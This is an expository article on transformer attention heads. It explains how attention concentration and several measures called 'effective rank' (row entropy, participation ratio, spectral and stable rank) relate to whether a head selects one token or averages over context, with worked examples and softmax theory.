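# Attention concentration and effective rank: when an attention head selects a token and when it averages over context

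## What an attention head computes and what its pattern is taken to show

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. Nearly all such models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for machine translation. Later models have kept its central part, the attention head, which moves information from one token's position to another's. BERT, an early language model used in much of the first research on attention, has 144 heads, and the more recent Qwen3-8B has 1,152.

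For each token, an attention head computes a set of weights, summing to 1, over the tokens of the text. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often judge a head by how concentrated these weights are. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, they describe the head as selecting that token and extracting a feature from it (a property of the input that the model represents). If the weight is spread over many tokens, they describe the head as averaging over the context. A number that measures this difference is often called "effective rank", but the term covers several quantities that do not always agree.

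### One head's output

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes every position separately. The heads and the perceptron add their outputs to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and much later work on heads follows their notation. Here x_i denotes the residual stream at position i when a head reads it. In the first layer, x_i holds little besides token i itself. In later layers, it also holds information that earlier heads have brought in from other positions.

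A head multiplies x_i by three learned matrices to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, a key, k_i = W_K x_i, and a value, v_i = W_V x_i. In the gloss that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives, the key is a label for the information a token offers, the value is the information itself, and the query stands for what the head needs at the current token. The head compares the query at position i with the key at position j by taking their dot product, which gives a score:

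s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

d_k is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow in magnitude with d_k. If the query and key entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries a typical unscaled score has a magnitude of about 8. They suspected that scores this large leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

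That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for position i into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{l≤i} exp(s_il)

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a position can attend to four tokens, and three of them have the same score. The fourth gets a weight of 0.48 if it scores 1 higher than the others, and 0.95 if it scores 4 higher. No finite score produces a weight of exactly 0 or 1 here, so "attends to one token" always means "puts nearly all its weight on one token".

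The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues fold W_O and W_V into a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, which gives the formula on which everything else rests:

o_i = Σ_{j≤i} a_ij W_OV x_j

The vector o_i is what this head adds to the residual stream at position i. The original paper describes all the heads of a layer as a single combined computation, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the layer's output is exactly the sum of the separate heads' outputs, which makes it reasonable to study one head by itself. The formula leaves out bias terms and the normalisation that most models apply before each read from the residual stream. Many models also alter queries and keys according to position, so a score can depend on distance as well as content.

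The condition j ≤ i in both sums is the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting each next token, and if a position could attend to later tokens, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of 0. The weights form the attention matrix A, with one row per reading position. The mask makes this matrix lower triangular, meaning that every entry above the diagonal is 0 (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of A is fully concentrated in every head of every such model.

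BERT has no causal mask, because it is trained to predict hidden words using the context on both sides. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found five BERT heads that on average put more than half their weight on the *next* token. No head in a model with a causal mask can do that, so counts of head types from BERT do not apply directly to current language models.

### Where to attend and what to carry over

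Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_k, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The head's computation therefore depends on its weights only through two matrices, W_QK and W_OV. W_QK is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the attended position and writes out. Both act on the same residual stream, but they are separate maps, so replacing W_OV would leave this head's attention weights unchanged.

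Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record every attention matrix, then run the model again with those matrices frozen. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The remaining complexity is all in how the model determines where to attend.

Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", as a single head may in the paper's one-layer models, also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV circuit then receives only "keep", with no information about which word attended to it, so it raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" in both places.

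*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which presents a tool for browsing heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a piece of rhyming verse. The largest contribution to the attention score came from a match between two features, one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied only the line break and not the rhyme, so someone who studied only the head's output would miss that rhyme helped determine where it attended.

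### Four patterns

The text "the cat sat and the" is long enough to tell four common patterns apart.

In the previous-token pattern, every token attends to the one before it. The last "the" attends to "and", and at each position i the head writes W_OV x_{i−1}. In the first-token pattern, every token attends to the opening "the", so the head writes the same vector, W_OV x_1, at every position. In the even pattern, a token divides its weight equally among the tokens it can attend to, including itself. The last "the" gives 0.2 to each of the five tokens, and the head writes W_OV times the mean of x_1 to x_5. In the induction pattern, a token attends to the token that followed its previous occurrence. The last "the" attends to "cat", and if the OV circuit copies, "cat" becomes a more likely continuation.

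Trained models contain recognisable versions of all four patterns. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) sorted heads from three small language models by type and found nine previous-token heads, six first-token heads, two induction heads and eleven heads in which each token attends to itself in Pythia 160M. The nearest match to the even pattern is in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found heads, mostly in the lower layers, that typically give no single word more than 10% of their weight. Real heads also mix patterns. For example, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token whenever the current token has not occurred before.

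In their pure form, previous-token, first-token and induction heads each put all of a row's weight on one token. Any measure that takes one row at a time will therefore score them alike, even though a first-token head writes the same vector at every position and a previous-token head writes a different vector at almost every position.

### The usual reading, and three claims inside it

The strongest version of the usual interpretation is that a head with concentrated weight has found something specific in the text and passes it on, while a head with spread weight summarises the context.

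In 2019, Clark and colleagues wrote that an attention weight "has a clear meaning", which is how much a word counts in computing the next representation. They described the output of BERT's broad heads as roughly "a bag-of-vectors representation of the sentence". In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on nested list problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, in which the answer often appears among the input tokens. They hid BERT's special marker tokens, one of which Clark and colleagues had found receives over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10, and rescaled the remaining weights. In most of the later layers, most of the remaining attention went to the correct answer, and they concluded that one could predict the model's output from the attention maps alone. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language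 Models* (2026) still uses this idea. It tests low attention entropy, meaning weight on few tokens, as a signal for choosing between layers, because it "may reflect strong reliance on specific evidence tokens".

Arithmetic supports this reading. If a_ij is 1, then o_i equals W_OV x_j, and no other position's vector enters the sum. If the weights are equal, o_i is W_OV times the average of the input vectors. Elhage and colleagues list several ways in which attention patterns mislead, but they grant that heads acting in isolation are "straightforwardly interpretable".

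But the reading combines three claims: that the head attends to one token, that the head passes on this token's content, and that one describable feature explains why it attended there. Each claim can be true when the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a head attends to one token is about the rows of A, and the weights can settle it if we examine enough texts and don't average too early. The layer-selection method, for instance, by default averages the weights of all the heads in a layer before computing entropy. Two heads that each attend to a different fixed token then look like one head that splits its weight equally between them. Averaging a single head's rows over positions causes the same problem, because a perfect previous-token head attends to a different token from every position, which makes its average row look spread out.

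Attention weights alone don't show how much of a token's content a head passes on, partly because value vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a value of length 1. In a row with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the token with 0.1 can therefore dominate the output, and a single token can also dominate the output of one of BERT's broad heads. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector instead of the weight. Elhage and colleagues scale their diagrams in a similar way, because heads often put their weight on a default token whose value is small (a phenomenon now known as an attention sink).

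Even when the attended position dominates the output, x_j is not the same as token j. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position, and by the last two layers 30% of tokens were no longer the largest contributor there. *InversionView* (2024) reports a case from a model's first layer, where the vectors do not yet contain information from other tokens. A head attended to one tens digit of an arithmetic problem, yet its output encoded the approximate size of another tens digit, between 4 and 8. The head would have attended to that other digit if it had been outside this range, so the lack of attention to it carried information about its size.

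Two experiments from 2026 point to different conclusions about how much the surrounding text matters. In one, *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that contained a name and asked for the name back. They then stopped the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position producing the answer attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model produced a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In three of the five prompt templates, the answering position's attention to the name hardly changed, so its attention weights did not reveal the problem. The experiment concerns a whole position and all its heads, but for a single head too, attending to a word does not guarantee that the exact word is passed on.

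In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models whose last third of layers computed values from the token embedding alone, without context. This slightly lowered a 12-layer model's prediction error, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. In these models, a deep head literally passes on "the token's content". In standard models, the values can also carry information from context, and the result doesn't show how much they do.

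An attention score is a single number, and it conceals how the two tokens interact, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". It did so because it attended to "Sally", but they do not consider this a useful explanation because it leaves out why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

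Their remedy is to write each residual stream as a sum of features, x_i ≈ Σ_a α_a f_a and x_j ≈ Σ_b β_b f_b. Leaving bias and error terms aside, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

s_ij ≈ Σ_a Σ_b α_a β_b (f_aᵀ W_QK f_b) / √d_k

For "Sally", the large terms pointed to two rules, a general preference for names and a specific one for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature on the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. The feature therefore mattered, though it was not the only one that did. A breakdown of one score also doesn't fully explain a weight, because the weight depends on every other token's score too.

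A head's weights may show it clearly selecting one token for reasons unrelated to the word itself. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

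Lee and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right answer in advance. They trained single heads to pick one of 16 items by matching two hidden properties, and most heads reached 99% accuracy. Swapping both properties between two items moved all the attention from one to the other, so the selection was sharp even though it rested, by design, on two features. The size of the head also affected what counted as one feature. With enough dimensions, a head split each property into finer parts than the experimenters had defined, and with too few it represented both properties in shared dimensions.

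## Three quantities called effective rank, worked out on small examples

Researchers use several single-number summaries of a head's attention weights to test whether it attends to one token. "Effective rank" can mean a property of one row of the attention matrix, of the whole matrix, or of the head's weights and outputs. Which of two heads has the higher effective rank can depend on the definition.

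### Counting the tokens in a row

The attention entropy of a_i, the i-th row of the attention matrix, is

H(a_i) = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

with natural logarithms, and with 0 log 0 counted as 0. It is 0 if one token has all the weight and log n if n tokens share it equally. Taking the exponential puts it on a scale of tokens:

effective token count = exp(H(a_i))

A row that splits its weight evenly over k tokens has a count of exactly k, however long the text is. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) relies on this when it treats entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of attended tokens. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, calls the same exponential the "effective number of sources", though the model there attends over the outputs of earlier layers, not over tokens. The name "effective rank" for this count comes from Leng, Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Tab-PET*, a study of transformers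 for tabular data. The name depends on an assumption about the value vectors, discussed below.

There are two common alternatives. One is 1/Σ_j a_ij², which Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) call the participation ratio in *Relevant and Irrelevant*. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses Σ_j a_ij² instead and calls it the "inverse participation ratio", so in that paper a small value means spread attention. The other alternative is the largest weight in the row, whose reciprocal is also on a scale of tokens. Clark and colleagues use this measure when they describe BERT's broad heads as giving no word more than 10% of their attention.

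All three quantities are equal on an even row. On any other row, the effective token count is the largest and the reciprocal of the maximum weight is the smallest, and the gap can be wide. Suppose a row over 100 tokens puts 0.60 on one token and spreads 0.40 evenly over the other 99, about 0.004 each. The entropy is 0.31 from the first token plus 2.20 from the rest, or 2.51, so the effective token count is 12.3. The sum of squares is 0.36 from the first token plus 0.0016 from the rest, so 1/Σa² is 2.8. The reciprocal of the maximum weight is 1.7.

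For this head, 1/Σa² gives between two and three tokens and the effective token count gives twelve, because squaring almost removes the small weights, while the entropy gets most of its value from them. If the same 0.40 were spread over 9,999 tokens, the effective token count would rise to 78 and 1/Σa² would stay at 2.8. Which number is more useful depends on the value vectors. If the 99 values all have the same length and point the same way, their weighted sum has 0.40 of that length, which is a substantial part of the output, but if they are perpendicular to each other, it has only 0.04 of that length.

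We can also describe concentration with a curve instead of a single number. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) plots the share of attention that the n most-attended tokens receive. In the example, the top token receives 60%, and it takes the top 76 tokens to reach 90%. The paper also notes that low entropy does not show whether the attended positions are relevant. None of these row measures can show that, because their values stay the same when the weights are shuffled among the tokens.

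### From token counts to rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its rows or columns. A graded version of rank uses the matrix's singular values. Any matrix acts as a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation, and the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … are the stretch factors. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a direction with a stretch of 0.001 counts as much as one with a stretch of 1.

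Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued replacement for use in signal processing. They divide each singular value by the total and take the exponential of the entropy:

p_k = σ_k / Σ_l σ_l

spectral effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

This is the same formula as the effective token count, with shares of stretch in place of attention weights. The spectral effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it doesn't change if we rescale, transpose or rotate the matrix. The paper's example is a 4×4 matrix of correlations with a parameter ρ. At ρ = 0.9 its singular values are 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01. The ordinary rank is 4, but the spectral effective rank is about 1.5.

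The stable rank, another graded version of rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, use both measures on attention matrices, along with a variant of the spectral effective rank that computes its shares from squared singular values.

Leng and colleagues' name for the row count makes sense if we consider what a head adds up at one position. Let v_j be the value vector of token j, and put the weighted values a_ij v_j side by side as the columns of a matrix M_i. Suppose that the value vectors are all perpendicular to each other and all have length c. The entry of M_iᵀM_i in row j and column l is a_ij a_il (v_j · v_l), which is c² a_ij² when j = l and 0 otherwise. The singular values of M_i are the square roots of these diagonal entries, so they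 are c a_i1, c a_i2 and so on. The weights sum to 1, so dividing by the total gives p_j = a_ij, and therefore

spectral effective rank of M_i = exp(H(a_i))

Under this assumption, the effective token count is the effective rank of the matrix whose columns the head adds together. The sum is a single vector, so it has rank 1 (or 0 if the columns cancel) whatever the weights were.

In their proof, Leng and colleagues use this count to stand for the rank of a head's outputs over many samples. That step works if the attention weights stay fixed and each input feature varies independently around 0 from sample to sample. Their features lie between 0 and 1, so the outputs also share a common average direction, which the count leaves out. They also give a closed form for a row in which one token has C times the weight of each of d others:

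(C + d) · exp(−C log C / (C + d))

Setting C = 148.5 and d = 99 gives the row with weights 0.60 and 0.40 again, and the formula gives 12.3. For large C they simplify the formula to 1 + d/C, which drops a logarithmic term and is exactly the reciprocal of the maximum weight. With C = 10,000 and d = 10, the full formula gives 1.010 and the simplified one gives 1.001.

Real value vectors don't satisfy the assumption, partly because they have too few dimensions. In the language model GPT-2 small, each value vector has 64 entries, so at most 64 of them can be perpendicular to each other. A row that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens has an effective token count of 1,000, but its weighted values have a rank of at most 64.

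The lengths and directions of the value vectors matter on short texts too. A row that gives 0.5 to each of two tokens has a count of 2. If the two value vectors point the same way, the weighted values have a spectral effective rank of 1. If they are perpendicular but one is ten times as long as the other, the effective rank is about 1.4. If they are equally long and point in opposite directions, they cancel and the head's output is zero.

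Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes all of this into account. With v_j now standing for the value after the output matrix has acted on it, the contribution of token j to the output o_i is

c_ij = a_ij · (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, v_j)

Like attention weights, the contributions in a row sum to 1, but a token's contribution is negative if its value opposes the output. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, these contributions were better than the raw weights at identifying the tokens that mattered for the models' predictions.

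Another problem is that when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. *On Identifiability in Transformers* therefore splits a head's weights into a part that affects the output, which it calls effective attention, and a part that does not. Effective attention can have negative entries, so its entropy is not always defined.

### Four matrices on four tokens

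The table compares the token count of a row with the rank of the whole attention matrix for four patterns on a text of four tokens. The rows of the last pattern differ, so its token count is the exponential of their mean entropy.

| Pattern | Effective token count | Spectral effective rank of A | Stable rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row on token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even weights, no mask | 4 | 1 | 1 |
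| Each row on its own token | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Even weights, causal mask | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

In the first pattern all four rows are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the only nonzero singular value is 2. In the second, all four rows are (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the only nonzero singular value is 1. Any nonzero matrix with identical rows has rank 1. A low rank of the whole matrix therefore means that the positions read the same thing, which can be a single token or an average.

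In the third pattern, A is the identity matrix, so each row selects a single token. All the singular values are 1, and the matrix has the highest possible rank, 4. The row count is 1 for this pattern and 4 for unmasked even attention, which fits the usual reading that a low value means selecting and a high value means averaging. The matrix rank reverses that reading, because it is 4 for this pattern and 1 for even attention. We therefore can't tell from an "effective rank" of 1 alone whether a head is selecting or averaging.

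The fourth pattern has rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), with entropies of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. The mean entropy is 0.79, and its exponential is 2.2. The singular values are 1.27, 0.58, 0.31 and 0.18. Dividing them by their sum gives shares of 0.54, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.08. The entropy of these shares is 1.14, and its exponential, the spectral effective rank, is 3.1. The squared singular values add up to 2.08, and the largest is 1.62, so the stable rank is 1.3.

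The mask raises the rank above 1 because it makes each position average over a different stretch of text. The size of the increase depends heavily on the formula. The ordinary rank is 4, Li and Yao's variant with squared singular values gives 2.0, and the participation ratio of the singular values, (Σσ)²/Σσ², gives 2.6. Dhingra (2025) shows in *Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets* that this participation ratio never exceeds the spectral effective rank.

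Li and Yao plot the singular values of even attention over 512 tokens. The unmasked matrix has one nonzero singular value, while the masked matrix has a long tail of them. The squared singular values of the masked matrix add up to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/512, or 6.8, and the largest singular value is between 1 and 2, so the stable rank is between 1.7 and 6.8.

A head in a causal model that attends only to earlier tokens cannot produce the identity matrix, so a previous-token head is a useful comparison. On four tokens, with the first attending to itself, its singular values are √2, 1, 1 and 0. Its spectral effective rank is just under 3.0, slightly lower than that of masked even attention, and its stable rank is 2, which is higher. The near-tie in spectral effective rank on four tokens is not a reliable guide to longer texts. On 512 tokens, the stable rank of the previous-token head is 256, against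 at most 6.8 for even attention.

Haggi-Mani and Rish computed the row entropy, the participation ratio and the spectral effective rank on the same attention matrices. They trained small transformers without a causal mask on random sequences of 16 symbols, in which each symbol depended on the one before it. This dependence faded within a few steps in some sequences and lasted much longer in others. They then varied the sequence length T from 16 to 128 and fitted each measure as a power of T.

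| Measure | Exponent, short-memory sequences | Exponent, long-memory sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Row entropy | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Participation ratio of rows | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Spectral effective rank of A | 0.20 in the first layer, falling to about 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.43 |

Only the spectral effective rank clearly separated the two kinds of sequence. The paper concludes that entropy fails because it ignores the value vectors, but the spectral effective rank of A ignores them too. A simpler explanation is that the rows were close to even for both kinds of sequence. Perfectly even rows have an entropy of log T, and fitting log T as a power of T over these lengths gives an exponent of 0.27. A participation ratio proportional to T is also consistent with rows that spread over a fixed share of the sequence.

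The small matrices suggest a way to interpret the difference in rank. In the later layers of the short-memory models, the rows spread their weight over more and more tokens while the rank of the matrix hardly changed, as would happen if every position computed nearly the same average. In the long-memory models, the rows were almost as broad but differed more from one position to the next.

Dhingra uses the spectral effective rank of A to measure a model's capacity, on the intuition that a low value means attention "focuses on a small number of directions". That is accurate, but directions are different from tokens. Unmasked even attention, for example, has one direction, and every token contributes to it.

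### Weights and outputs

The term "effective rank" is also applied to matrices that contain no attention weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports it for query, key and value weights, but computes it as (Σσ)²/Σσ². On the singular values of the masked even matrix, this formula gave 2.6 and Roy and Vetterli's gave 3.1, so figures from the two formulas are not directly comparable. By either formula, the maximum for a head in GPT-2 small is 64, because each of its query, key, value and output matrices is 768 by 64. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare that model's heads by the directions their weights span. They assume that each matrix spans all 64 dimensions, and their measure does not depend on the size of the singular values.

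The rank of a head's weights does not depend on the text. It describes how many dimensions the head can read or write, and it does not limit how sharply the head attends. For example, if a head attends only to the first token and its W_OV has 64 equal singular values, the spectral effective rank of W_OV is 64. But the head writes the same vector at every position, so its outputs have rank 1.

To get the rank of the outputs, we stack the vectors o_i for all positions as the rows of a matrix O. This matrix is A times the matrix of values, again after the output matrix has acted on them. If those values are perpendicular and all of length c, then OOᵀ = c²AAᵀ, so the outputs have the same spectral effective rank as A. We used the same assumption to turn a row's token count into a rank, but that rank can be far from the rank of the outputs. In unmasked even attention over four tokens, for example,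 each position combines four directions, but the outputs all lie along one direction.

Without the assumption, the ordinary rank of O still cannot exceed the rank of A or of the values, but its spectral effective rank can exceed both of theirs. For example, the diagonal matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) each have a spectral effective rank of about 1.4, but their product, diag(10, 10), has a spectral effective rank of 2. A low spectral effective rank of A therefore does not guarantee a low one for the outputs.

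The rows of O can also come from different samples. Leng and colleagues trained a single-layer, single-head transformer on 15 data sets and took each sample's vector just before the final prediction as a row. As they strengthened the position information attached to each column of the table, the mean spectral effective rank of these vectors fell from 38.0 to 1.5. According to their theory, the rank falls because attention concentrates on the same column for every sample. A head that picked a different column for each sample could be just as concentrated and still produce outputs of high rank.

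### Choices that change the score

After choosing a formula, researchers must still decide how to treat texts of different lengths, whether to include the first token, and when to average. These decisions can change a score by more than the difference between two heads' scores.

Entropy can be at most log n, where n is the number of tokens a position can attend to, so its maximum rises with n. Many papers therefore divide entropy by log n to get a score between 0 and 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to remove the growth that comes from context length alone. With a causal mask, n should be the number of tokens visible from each row. The first row must then be left out, because log 1 is 0 and we can't divide by it. Every remaining row of the masked even matrix scores exactly 1, so the head that had a count of 2.2 out of 4 now gets the score of a head that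 spreads its attention as widely as it can.

Normalised entropy no longer shows how many tokens are involved. A value of 0.5 means an effective count of √n, which is 10 tokens out of 100 but 100 out of 10,000. The division also doesn't remove every effect of length. Suppose a head scores one token 4 higher than all the others, which are tied. That token's weight is 0.95 among 4 tokens, 0.36 among 100 and 0.05 among 1,000. The effective token count rises from 1.3 to 37 to 856, and the normalised entropy from 0.19 to 0.78 to 0.98, even though the gap in scores stays the same. *Scale-invariant Attention* instead measures entropy separately within ranges of distance, such as 10 to 100 tokens back and 100 to 1,000 tokens back.

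Dropping the first token has an even larger effect if a head uses it as an attention sink. Suppose the first token is the one with weight 0.60 in the row above. If we remove it and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the effective token count rises from 12.3 to 99. With 0.99 on the first token and 0.01 spread evenly over the others, the count rises from 1.1 to 99, but the new count covers only the remaining 1% of the head's attention.

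There can be good reasons to do this. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, remove a classification token from image models and rescale the rows, because they also measure how far across the image each head attends, and this token has no position in the image. It is less obvious which tokens to remove from a text. In their removal tests, Cunningham and Cirone set aside every token whose vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the opening marker, which can include tokens other than the first.

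Averaging attention weights before taking the entropy can make a sharp head look spread out, because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. For the 4×4 identity matrix, averaging the rows first raises the effective number from 1 to 4. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) averages first on purpose. In its model, image patches exchange information through 49 intermediate vectors. For the stage where patches read from these vectors, averaging over patches first gives an effective number of 37, so the patches together use most of the vectors, though each patch could still be reading from just one.

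The same choice arises for heads. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) computes entropy for each head and then averages, while Li and colleagues first average the weights of all the heads in a layer. In a layer of 32 heads that each attend to a different single token, the first method gives a count of 1 and the second gives 32. A low score from the second method still shows that nearly all the heads are concentrated on the same few tokens, but a high score doesn't show whether the individual heads are concentrated or diffuse. Li and colleagues describe the highest-scoring fifth of tokens in a model's response as drawing on diffuse context, which may be true of the layer even if each of its heads is selecting a single token.

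Computing a score for every row and averaging last avoids this problem, but the result still depends on whether we average the entropies or the counts. For the masked even matrix, the exponential of the mean entropy is 2.2, and the mean of the four counts is 2.5. The difference can be much larger when a head behaves differently on different inputs. If half of its rows have a count of 1 and half have a count of 100, the exponential of the mean entropy is 10 and the mean count is 50.5. No row of this head attends to 10 tokens or to 50, and only the full distribution of counts would show that the head selects half the time and averages the other half.

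## Theory: when softmax selects, when it averages, and what rank results

A token that leads all the others by a fixed score gets less weight in a longer text, as the earlier example of a lead of 4 showed. The softmax formula shows how large the lead must be for a head to select the token. Suppose one token's score exceeds those of n − 1 equal competitors by m. Its weight is then

a = e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

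The weight reaches one half when m = log(n − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. A lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens, but only 0.015 among 10,000. A weight of 0.95 requires a lead of log(n − 1) + 2.9, which is 12.2 for 10,000 tokens. At any length, the weight rises gradually from 0.05 to 0.95 as the lead grows by 5.9, with the midpoint near log n.

Real competitors rarely have equal scores, but the formula stays exact for any row if we measure the lead from the logarithm of the competitors' average exponentiated score. This average depends mostly on the closest competitors. Suppose that, among 10,000 tokens, nine trail the top token by 1 and the other 9,990 trail it by 12. The top token gets a weight of only 0.23, but the ten leading tokens together get 0.99. The row therefore averages over a few tokens and gives almost no weight to the rest.

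Selecting a group of tokens also takes a smaller lead than selecting one. If k of n tokens tie for the top score, together they hold more than half the weight once their lead over the rest exceeds log((n − k)/k). For ten tokens out of 10,000, the threshold is 6.9, compared with 9.2 for a single token.

### Longer texts and bounded scores

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a standard transformer cannot meet this rising threshold at every text length. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest of the n scores in a row. The largest exponentiated score is e^δ times the smallest, and the sum in the denominator is at least n times the smallest, so no weight can exceed e^δ/n. By the same argument, no weight can fall below e^(−δ)/n. If δ is bounded, every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

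The rest of the proof shows that there is such a ceiling. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors lie in a closed, bounded region. The perceptrons are continuous functions, so they map this region to another closed, bounded one, and attention only takes weighted averages. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded in every layer, and so do their dot products. The proof covers only heads that can attend to the whole text, not those restricted to a window of nearby tokens.

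The context length at which this matters depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At the end of that file, a head with a spread of 5.7 cannot give any token more than about 7% of its weight, even if every other token has the lowest possible score. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow a weight above 0.99 at 4,000 tokens and above one half at two million. The largest in the 7-billion-parameter model was 32.7. The theorem therefore rules out sharp selection at these lengths for many heads, but it barely constrains the heads with the widest spreads.

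They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 53.8% on sets of 1,024, and its attention weights became visibly more even as the sets grew. A head that appears to select one item on short inputs can therefore average over many on long ones, with the same learned parameters.

The obvious remedy is to lower the temperature, which means multiplying the scores by a number greater than 1. As that number grows without limit, all the weight goes to the top-scoring token, but on large sets that token is more often the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues instead lowered the temperature by an amount that depended on the row's entropy. Accuracy on sets of 1,024 rose from 53.8% to 57.7%. They call the method ad hoc. It leaves the scores bounded, so the theorem still applies.

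### Multiplying the scores by a function of length

Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with n removes the ceiling. Several models already do this, often with a factor proportional to log n. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed this choice in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, using a simplified layer whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and the layer multiplies all scores by γ log n. A token's score with itself then leads its other scores by (1 − ρ)γ log n, which exceeds log n when γ > 1/(1 − ρ).

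Below that threshold, the weights become even as n grows, and above it each token attends only to itself. If the tokens start with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the layer's output replaces them, the similarity tends to 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at it, and 0.5 above it. So a multiplier of log n allows a head to select at every length, but whether it does depends on the gaps between its scores.

Other analyses give different growth rates. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt study attention before training, when the weights are random and the scores follow a normal distribution. Attention changes from spread to concentrated when the standard deviation of the scores reaches a multiple of √(log n), where n is the number of tokens. For perpendicular tokens of unit size, this threshold is √(2 log n), or 3.7 for 1,024 tokens.

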